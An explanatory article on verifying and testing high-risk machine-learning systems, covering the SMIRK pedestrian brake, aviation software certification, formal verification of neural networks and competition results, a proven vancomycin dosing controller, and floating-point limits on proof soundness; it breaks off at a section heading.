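# Verification and Real-World Testing of High-Risk Machine-Learning Systems

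## What must be shown before a high-risk machine-learning system is used?

Verification and real-world testing of machine learning mean gathering evidence, before and during use, that a system built from data does what it should. This matters most for high-risk systems, whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that helps to steer cars, read medical scans, screen job applicants or identify suspects. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "high-risk" for a legal category with its own duties. Computer scientists prove theorems about neural networks, statisticians estimate failure rates from samples, and medical and road-safety researchers compare what happens to people with and without a system. Each kind of evidence is relevant to a different question, but people often mistake a good result on one question for an answer to another.

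*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a small system that illustrates these differences, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians called SMIRK. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle, but they published its requirements and safety argument in full so that outsiders can inspect them. A radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, a neural network processes the camera image and reports whether it contains a pedestrian. Two further checks reject images unlike the training data and physically absurd detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a detection passes both, the car brakes at full power. The system can fail by missing a pedestrian, which may well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake without reason, known as ghost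 braking, which can kill too and which the driver has no chance to counteract.

An engineer who has to approve this brake wants numerical requirements. Borg and colleagues ask for 93% accuracy on pedestrians within 80 metres, a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, and no more than 0.1% false detections per image. In 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, the network must also miss the pedestrian at most once. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others. If each frame independently had a 7% chance of a miss, about 4% of five-frame runs would contain two or more misses, four times the 1% allowed. The team took the 93% figure from a worked example in the guidance it followed and then checked it in simulation. It did not derive the figure from a tolerable number of deaths.

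The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), suggests that authorities ask any applicant what the system should not do, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and how anyone will detect a decline in performance after release. EASA wrote these questions for aviation, but they apply equally well to cars. The first question has an exact answer for SMIRK, which is meant to operate only on single-lane country roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a speed of no more than 70 km/h. Engineers call these intended conditions of use the operating domain.

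Pedestrians need to know whether the car will brake for them. The simulator offered the SMIRK team eight human figures, and the only children were boys and the only road workers were men. The requirements cover only upright people, so they exclude anyone who has fallen in the road. The numbers above also don't measure whether streets are safer with this kind of braking system than without it.

### How a learned model comes about

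SMIRK contains both written code and a learned model. Time to collision is roughly distance divided by closing speed. A programmer can write that as a line of code, and a colleague can read it and work out the result for any distance and speed. Nobody knows how to write a similar line that determines whether an image contains a pedestrian.

So developers collect examples instead. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide the work into managing data, training, verifying and deploying. The developers gather images and label each one with the right answer. They choose a type of model, here a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers by which it multiplies are its weights. Write xᵢ for an image, uᵢ for its label and h_θ for the network with weights θ. Training then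 searches for weights that make the average error on the examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

where n is the number of examples and the loss function ℓ scores how far an output lies from its label.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), which covers the aerospace, rail and car industries, gives several reasons why a trained model can fall short of the function its developers wanted. The chosen family of networks may contain no function that fits the task well. The examples are only a sample of the inputs that matter, and training may settle on weights that are not the best even for those examples. Unlike conventional software, which follows written instructions, a learned model gets its behaviour largely from data. This matters to anyone who has to approve such a model because, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, the data encode the requirements.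 A gap in the data is therefore a gap in what the developers asked for, whether or not they noticed it.

Developers hold some data back from training because a network can do well on its training examples and badly on others. The SMIRK team simulated 616 walks for each of eight pedestrian figures, 4,928 scenarios in all. It trained the network on three of the figures and kept three others for the final test: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker.

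Testing means running a system on chosen or sampled cases like these and judging the results. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Both are forms of verification, which checks whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones, that is, whether the system serves the needs of its intended users. Machine-learning developers, as Ashmore and colleagues warn, use "validation" to mean repeatedly scoring a half-trained model in order to adjust its training, so a model they call "validated" may have passed only that scoring.

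### How aviation checks written software

Passenger aviation is the usual benchmark for safety-critical software. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, limits how often each class of failure may occur, according to its severity. A major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure, which could kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion hours, for a catastrophic failure, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

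The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident statistics and a round-number guess about how many failure conditions an aircraft has. By the International Federation of Airworthiness's account, if aircraft systems caused a tenth of accidents, they caused four per ten million flight hours. The target was set lower, at less than one per ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), because it was meant to improve safety. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gave each condition a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

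A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer demonstrates this figure by flying. For hardware, engineers can estimate a system's failure rate by combining the known failure rates of its parts. Software faults come from mistakes in the requirements, design or code rather than from wear, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. It instead accepts development assurance, a disciplined process that is stricter the more harm a fault could do. Two industry standards describe this process. ARP 4754 covers deriving each system's requirements from those of the aircraft, and DO-178C covers the software.

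*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-178C, which has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. At level A, developers link every system requirement to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements and source code, and link all of these to tests. The links must also run backwards, so code that traces to no requirement counts as a defect even if it works. Someone other than the author reviews the evidence. The developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercised, because untested lines may hide faults. The target of 10⁻⁹ determines how strict this process must be, but the process never measures whether the software meets that target.

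*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. But this claim depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified when a sensor supplied false readings. The requirements were wrong, and tracing code back to requirements does not correct them.

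### Where the chain breaks

A learned model fails several of these checks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explains why. "Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" is a good system requirement, but DO-178C also calls for lower-level requirements precise enough to write code from. A detector has none, because it learned its behaviour from examples. Nor can a reviewer trace its weights to anything, because humans cannot interpret them one by one. Full test coverage becomes trivial to achieve, because every image passes through all the network's neurons and a single test case yields 100%, whereas written code would need a great deal of careful testing to reach that score.

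Borg and colleagues replace the missing link with one from requirements to data. For example, their requirement that the network recognise pedestrians in any upright pose leads to a requirement that the images show an upright person from every angle the car's camera can capture. An auditor can check that those images exist, but only the finished network's behaviour can show whether it learned from them what the team intended. The link to the network itself is also weak in aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists as an open challenge how to define the operating domain and trace it down to the network.

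Zietsman and others trace the breakdown largely to non-determinism, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. For a detector like SMIRK's, that seems to emphasize the wrong cause. Its training involves chance, but once the developers freeze the weights, the network is fixed software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs of such models are "neither random nor unpredictable". Even a repeatable network can lack detailed requirements to check it against.

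Regulators have so far accepted learned models only at the low end of the scale. The FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to certify, at level D, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who are free to ignore it. A draft industry standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that stop learning before deployment, and nothing above level C. In August 2025 its drafters aimed to publish it in June 2026, but Zietsman, writing in June 2026, gives December as the target. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreed guidance for levels A and B, so aviation has no settled way to certify a learned model for functions where the 10⁻⁹ target applies.

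### The missing specification and the oracle problem

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification for the time-to-collision calculation is its formula. A specification for the detector would have to identify which of the possible grids of pixels show a pedestrian, and engineers train a network because nobody can write that down. SMIRK's makers require that the component "shall perform as required in all situations" the car may encounter within its operating domain, but this requirement doesn't identify which images it covers.

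A machine-learning system can fail even when no part has broken and the code has no errors. The car industry has one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards from malfunctions and another, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when everything works as designed. A detector that misses a child in an unusual coat falls under the second.

A related difficulty is that a test needs an oracle, an independent way to know the right answer for each input. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs without one as "non-testable" in 1982, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) extends the point to learned models in general, arguing that they have no defined expected outputs. That claim is too strong for a detector with labelled images. For SMIRK, the simulator supplies the position of every pedestrian, pixel by pixel. People have to label images from real roads by hand, and they can label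 only a small fraction of what a car will encounter. In some uses, the right answer is never known. For example, an employer does not find out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Some methods can partly substitute for known correct outputs. In Weyuker's pseudo-oracle method, testers build several systems for the same task, give them the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of error. This misses mistakes that all the systems share. Metamorphic testing checks the relation between outputs instead. For example, a system that detects a pedestrian in a photograph should also detect one in a slightly darker copy, and a tester can check this without a label. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,267 such test runs on three language models. A manual check of 937 flagged violations found that only about 60% were real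 faults. Human labels caught more faults but cost much more. The cheaper methods therefore find errors worth fixing, but the number of violations they flag is a poor estimate of how often a system is wrong.

### Three kinds of claim

What people assert about a system like SMIRK comes in three forms, and each calls for its own evidence.

The first is that a property holds for all inputs in a set. For example, the property might be that the network reports a pedestrian, and the set might be all images that differ from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most a small amount in each pixel. A proof can establish this claim, and a single counterexample refutes it. The claim covers only the stated property and set. A network that reports a pedestrian in every image would satisfy it, but would also make the car brake when no pedestrian is there.

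The second claim is that the failure rate is no higher than a chosen number, or Pr(error) ≤ p, for inputs drawn from some distribution D, such as the scenes that drivers meet on country roads in daylight. One failure does not refute this claim. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) notes that a single unexpected output is not necessarily a bug in a system that developers judge by its average performance. The evidence is a sample, which supports the claim only as far as it resembles D. Failure rates in different units are not directly comparable. SMIRK's permitted 7% counts missed detections in a component with a driver as backup, while aviation's 10⁻⁹ counts catastrophes per hour of flight. Someone also has to choose p. Aviation has set a number, but Levy and Perl find none in the EU AI Act or the other main AI frameworks.

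The third thing that must be shown is that using the system leaves people better off. This requires comparing what happens with and without the brake, which can't be done by examining the network alone. A brake that misses 7% of pedestrians could still save many lives, because it acts when the driver has already failed to. But even a far more accurate brake could increase deaths if drivers came to rely on it and watched the road less, or if its rare ghost braking caused rear-end collisions.

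## What does a formal proof about a neural network establish?

An engineer might want to show that SMIRK's detector reports a pedestrian in every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph of a pedestrian. Testing cannot cover all of these images. A 100-by-100-pixel photograph with three colour values per pixel contains 30,000 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 14,000 digits. A formal proof can cover all of them at once because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function.

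Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and P for the required property. The claim is then:

for all x in X, f(x) satisfies P

A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. It proves the claim by showing that no counterexample exists.

The multiplications and additions in a network come in layers, each ending with a simple non-linear step. In many networks that step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a small ReLU network that computes exactly the larger of two numbers, and another with the same layout but less tidy weights. The second network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Judging by these three tests, it also roughly computes the maximum,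 but it could be badly wrong for some other pair of inputs. A proof that its output is close to the maximum for every pair in a stated range would rule out such an error within that range.

### Properties that engineers can write down

Because nobody can write down which images show a pedestrian, researchers prove narrower properties instead. The most studied is local robustness:

argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

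Here x is one image and x′ is any altered version of it. The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the largest change allowed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 allows each value to change by one brightness step. The network gives each class a score, and argmax picks the class with the highest. The formula does not contain the correct class, so if the network misclassifies a child as a bush in the original photograph, a proof of robustness guarantees the same mistake in every allowed altered version.

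Other properties are closer to what an engineer would put in a requirements document. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe three networks from Collins Aerospace that use sensor readings from several successive moments to estimate how much longer an aircraft part, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, will last. Maintenance crews could use the estimate to decide when to replace the part, and pilots could see it in flight. Collins asks for robustness when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%. It also asks for monotonicity, which means that when readings shift in a given direction, the estimate must move in the appropriate direction. For example, signs of heavier wear should never lengthen the predicted life. Other requirements are "if-then" properties, which say that if the readings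 lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range. Some fairness requirements have the same logical form, such as the requirement that an applicant's sex alone never changes a score.

These networks are small enough for current tools to check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that seven tools settled all 62 Collins claims, proving 45 and refuting 17. Each refutation gives the engineers a specific set of readings for which the network breaks the requirement.

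### A proof by hand

A network with two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose someone claims that y never exceeds 1.5. The claim is true because y is the distance between the two numbers, which cannot exceed 1. A verifier has only the weights, so it has to check the claim by calculation.

The method that takes the least computation is to pass ranges through the network. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is valid, but it does not prove that y ≤ 1.5. It does not refute the claim either, because no input can give y = 2; x₁ − x₂ would have to equal both 1 and −1. The method treats the neurons as independent, so it includes impossible combinations of their values. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

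It can get further by splitting the problem:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is x₁ − x₂, so y ≤ 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is x₂ − x₁, so again y ≤ 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, and in both y stays below 1.5, which proves the claim.

Calculating limits layer by layer is called bound propagation. Branch and bound combines it with splitting. The verifier computes bounds, splits wherever they are too loose, and repeats until it either proves the claim in every branch or finds a counterexample. Verifiers can split on the sign of a neuron's input, as here, or divide the range of an input into smaller pieces.

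Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both neurons by this line gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the claim follows without splitting. This works because the line preserves how each neuron depends on the inputs, which a plain range discards. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true curves can add up from layer to layer, so splitting is often still necessary. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

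A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" no matter how long it runs. Either type can be sound, meaning that every claim it reports as proved is true, and answering "unknown" doesn't make a verifier unsound. In practice, a complete verifier can also run out of time before giving an answer.

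### Collision avoidance and the cost of certainty

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to produce its advice. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

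One of the ten properties that researchers check is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards this one. In the formal version, X is a box of distances, angles and speeds, and P requires that some other advisory score lower than "clear of conflict". The property covers infinitely many encounters, and a pilot or regulator would clearly care about it. Researchers can state properties like this because all five inputs are physical quantities rather than pixels.

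In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that they applied to these networks. In *Vancomycert*, a study of automated drug dosing, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) count it among the first sound and complete tools for deep networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It first lets some neurons' inputs and outputs violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Delaying the splits matters because 300 neurons with two cases each allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

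Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide in a reasonable time, for every possible network, whether a counterexample exists. They proved this by translating logic puzzles into networks. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one neuron per condition, and a few more to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that was fast for every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, including those for which no fast method is known.

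This result is about the worst case, and actual networks are often much easier to verify. The competition includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools settled all of them. The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds each, and many of these took only about two seconds.

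Of those 186 claims, 139 are true and 47 are false. For each false claim, there is an encounter in which the network does what the property forbids. Such an encounter would not necessarily end in a collision, because each property concerns one network's scores at one moment.

An incomplete method can leave many true claims unproved. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic, incomplete tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and tries linear bounds but never splits. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 of the 139 true claims about the same networks, while five more elaborate tools proved them all. But on a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 claims, so an incomplete method is sometimes enough.

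### How far verifiers have come

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Its 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks, each a collection of networks with properties to prove or refute. The organisers ran all tools on rented computers of equal cost, allowed each benchmark about six hours, and had the teams fix their settings before seeing the final cases. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero. Guessing was therefore a poor strategy, because a tool needed more than 15 right answers for each wrong one to score above zero.

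The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. The table, based on results from Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues, shows how many claims α,β-CROWN settled by proof or counterexample.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone stable | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
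| Small image classifiers (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

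In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A competitive verifier used to take a specialist team years to build, so this faster development may make the tools much more widely available.

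### Why the number of parameters misleads

Several things besides size affect how hard a network is to verify. In the table, the verifier settled every claim about the largest network but fewer than two thirds of the claims about classifiers almost 2,000 times smaller.

The difficulty of verification depends partly on how many inputs can vary. The generated-image benchmark joins two networks. The first takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a camera image of a car at that distance, and the second estimates the distance from the image. Some of these pairs have 68 million parameters, but a verifier has only five inputs to consider. This design also gets around the missing specification, because "a car 20 metres ahead" now corresponds to a definite set of images. However, the proof covers only the images that the first network can generate, and a real camera might produce others.

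The size of the permitted change to the input also matters. The properties for VGGNet-16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. There are only 18 of these properties, so a tool can spend 20 minutes on each, compared with 100 seconds for the small vision transformers. In another benchmark, for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 claims about networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But those claims concern camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot's camera will surely move further than that.

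Ladner and colleagues also report how larger changes affect classifiers trained specifically to be provable. One design classified 84% of a set of small photographs correctly, and for 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the correct answer. When the developers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 57%, and α,β-CROWN could prove the stronger guarantee for only 35%. These percentages are averages over a test set. Each proof covers only small changes to one photograph, so predicting how the network will classify a new photograph still requires statistics.

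The shares also depend on which cases the benchmark authors chose. For the vision transformers and the 100-class and 200-class classifiers, they removed claims that a simple method could prove. For the transformers, they also left out images for which an attack had succeeded. The 62% for transformers is therefore a share of the difficult cases, and it would be higher on ordinary ones. The way a network is written can matter too. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, because more of its neurons can switch between their two cases.

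A verification tool can settle a claim by disproving it, so a settled claim does not necessarily mean that the network is safe. The traffic-sign benchmark has three networks, which recognise German road signs with accuracies of 82% to 96%. It uses three images for each network and five sizes of change, which gives 45 claims of robustness. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of them, and no tool proved any of them in either year. Testers who looked only at accuracy could have thought well of the best of these networks.

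The closest benchmark to a system like SMIRK is an object detector. The property to be proved is that the detector still detects the right object at least once after any small change to the image. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. However, its developers had replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network, and the images were only 52 pixels square. Verifiers can therefore prove useful properties of simplified detectors for small changes to particular images, but they are far from covering every scene on a country road.

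### How far to trust a verifier

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a proof is harder to check because most verifiers report only that the property holds. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers, usually detects a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Its organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

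A reported proof can be wrong because verifiers are software and contain bugs. One 2025 benchmark consisted entirely of false claims with well-hidden counterexamples. The verifier CORA reported proofs of 18 of them, and NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12. Rounding in computer arithmetic can cause errors even when a verifier's mathematics is right. In 2026, ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims in a benchmark of vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may use a better method, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the vision-transformer benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. A regulator would do well to ask for the same result from a second, independently written verifier.

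### Proving that a dosing system never gives too much

A proof about a network is most useful as part of an argument about a whole system. Sirman and colleagues attempt such an argument for vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little of the drug leaves the infection untreated, but too much can damage the kidneys. They cite a clinical study in which 31.7% of patients suffered kidney damage from the drug. They aim to show that a network choosing the doses can never push the drug's concentration in the blood above a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

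The network is small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and roughly 9,000 parameters. Every 12 hours it takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. A standard verifier can analyse this network but not the patient's drug level, which rises and falls along a curve between doses. The team therefore splits the argument in two.

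The curve comes from a simple model that treats the body as a single container. A dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it removes it, and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The rise is greatest at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), which does not depend on the dose. The peak is therefore simply K · D, where K is a constant for the patient. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the network's dose, one condition is enough:

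c + K · f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c between 0 and C_safe

For example, if the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, the next dose may add at most 6 units at its peak. All the exponentials are contained in K, so the condition is linear and a network verifier can check it. The team used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and required the condition to hold for all temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, and a range of white cell counts.

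The rest of the argument is a proof by induction over the doses, written in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the concentration is below the limit when a dose is due, the condition keeps it below the limit until the next one. By then, the drug from earlier doses is already declining, provided that doses are at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to reach its peak. The same reasoning then applies to every later dose. Tools that instead follow the network and the patient step by step accumulate approximation errors and can give guarantees only for a limited period.

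The result is elegant, and I expect the method to be useful for other controllers with a similar structure. But the theorem covers only the upper limit on the dose, so a network that gave every patient a tiny, useless dose would satisfy it. The team did not evaluate how well its trained network chooses doses, since the purpose was to demonstrate the method. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, whose doses followed a fixed rule, and no real patient was involved at any stage.

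The model of the body is also considerably simplified. It assumes that patients swallow the drug, although hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein. More accurate models with several compartments exist. The theorem's running total counts only the drug from the controller's doses, so after the first dose it omits any drug that was in the blood before that dose. The Rocq proof also assumes that Marabou's answer is correct without checking it, so a bug in Marabou, or in the software that connects the two, could invalidate the conclusion.

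Perhaps the most serious limitation for a patient is that someone must supply fixed values for kₐ, kₑ and V before the check. How fast the body removes the drug depends on the kidneys. If they begin to fail during treatment, the drug stays in the blood longer than the model predicts, and the guarantee no longer applies to that patient.

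## Why can a network with a proof still fail in use?

A proof about SMIRK's detector would show that a mathematical function has a stated property for a stated set of inputs. Even if the proof is correct, the system can still fail if the program on the car's chip computes something different from that function, if the property does not ensure that the detector recognises pedestrians, or if images from the street fall outside the stated set.

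### The program and the function

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The double-precision format holds every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) but has no room for 2⁵³ + 1, which the computer normally rounds back to 2⁵³. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the steps:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

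In exact arithmetic, both equal 1. In single precision, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

Each neuron often adds up hundreds or thousands of products. A graphics processor splits these sums among parallel threads, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library, the number of images in a batch, and sometimes chance. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on two computers, or on one computer at different times.

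In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the installed program can produce. The team proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Passing ranges through a network, with a little widening at each step for rounding, gives safe bounds for one order of addition, but adding the same numbers in another order can produce a result outside them. There is also no obvious worst order to check. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the most extreme result, and the team suspects that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

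They then tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a method used in the competition winner α,β-CROWN. The test networks were digit classifiers that the team had designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. On a graphics processor, one of them classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in batches of ten images, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time. All ten configurations detected the problem in that network, but all ten missed it in two others, one sensitive to precision and one to order, so none was practically sound. The second of these never showed the problem in the eight computing environments the team tried. The team argues that a verifier should flag it anyway, because nobody can list every order that a complex computer might use.

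An honest developer is very unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so these results matter most to someone who accepts networks from suppliers they do not trust. But proofs can also be false for networks that nobody has tampered with, as Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. In their cases, the network was only just robust for the images involved, so a rounding error was enough to change the answer, and a proof with some margin would probably have held.

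One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum is too large for the format, and the remaining rounding errors have known limits. Szász and colleagues consider this a possible route to practical soundness.

Another remedy is for the verifier to model the rounding. PyRAT came third in the 2025 verification competition, and Kaulen and colleagues report that its developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but they know of no method that is sound when the order of addition varies at random. They expect a verifier to be sound in practice only if the network runs on a deterministic computer and the verifier follows that computer's precision, rounding and order of operations exactly. A regulator could therefore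 ask the supplier to keep the chip, library, batch size and precision fixed, and to state them as part of the claim.

Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file, and give the file to a verifier. If the export changes how the network treats the edges of an image, for example, the verifier may correctly prove a property of the wrong network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network once, in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs, and uses that definition both to run the network and to verify it. It also models single-precision arithmetic bit by bit and checks bounds from outside verifiers instead of trusting them.

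So far, this works only on a small scale. Of 30 robustness claims about digit classifiers, the methods inside Lean proved 6. An outside verifier produced bounds sufficient for 13, but those claims count as proved only once Lean has checked the bounds. Modelling the arithmetic exactly is also slow. One stage in the design of a controller took 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the usual training software. The fast code for graphics processors remains outside the proof. TorchLean records as an assumption that this code matches the definition, so an auditor can see the assumption and test it.

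### A correct proof of the wrong property

Suppose someone proves that SMIRK's detector is robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value of one photograph. If a pedestrian in a dark coat (pixel value 0.2) moves one pixel sideways against a pale road (0.7), the pixels at the edge of the coat change by 0.5, more than 60 times the limit. A cloud that dims the scene by a tenth changes the road pixels by 0.07, about nine times the limit. The proof therefore covers almost no other photograph of the same pedestrian, probably not even the camera's next frame.

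In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism for aircraft that steer by camera. They note that a proof of robustness to pixel noise does not cover changes in lighting or skid marks on the runway.

Pedestrians need the network to recognise them wherever they appear, but nobody can specify that requirement exactly. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous external concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Requirements stated in physical quantities, like those for ACAS Xu, avoid part of this difficulty. For example, "the car stops before it reaches the obstacle" refers only to distance and speed. But it describes a moving car over several seconds, so a proof has to cover the brakes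 and the camera as well as the network.

### Proving something about the whole loop

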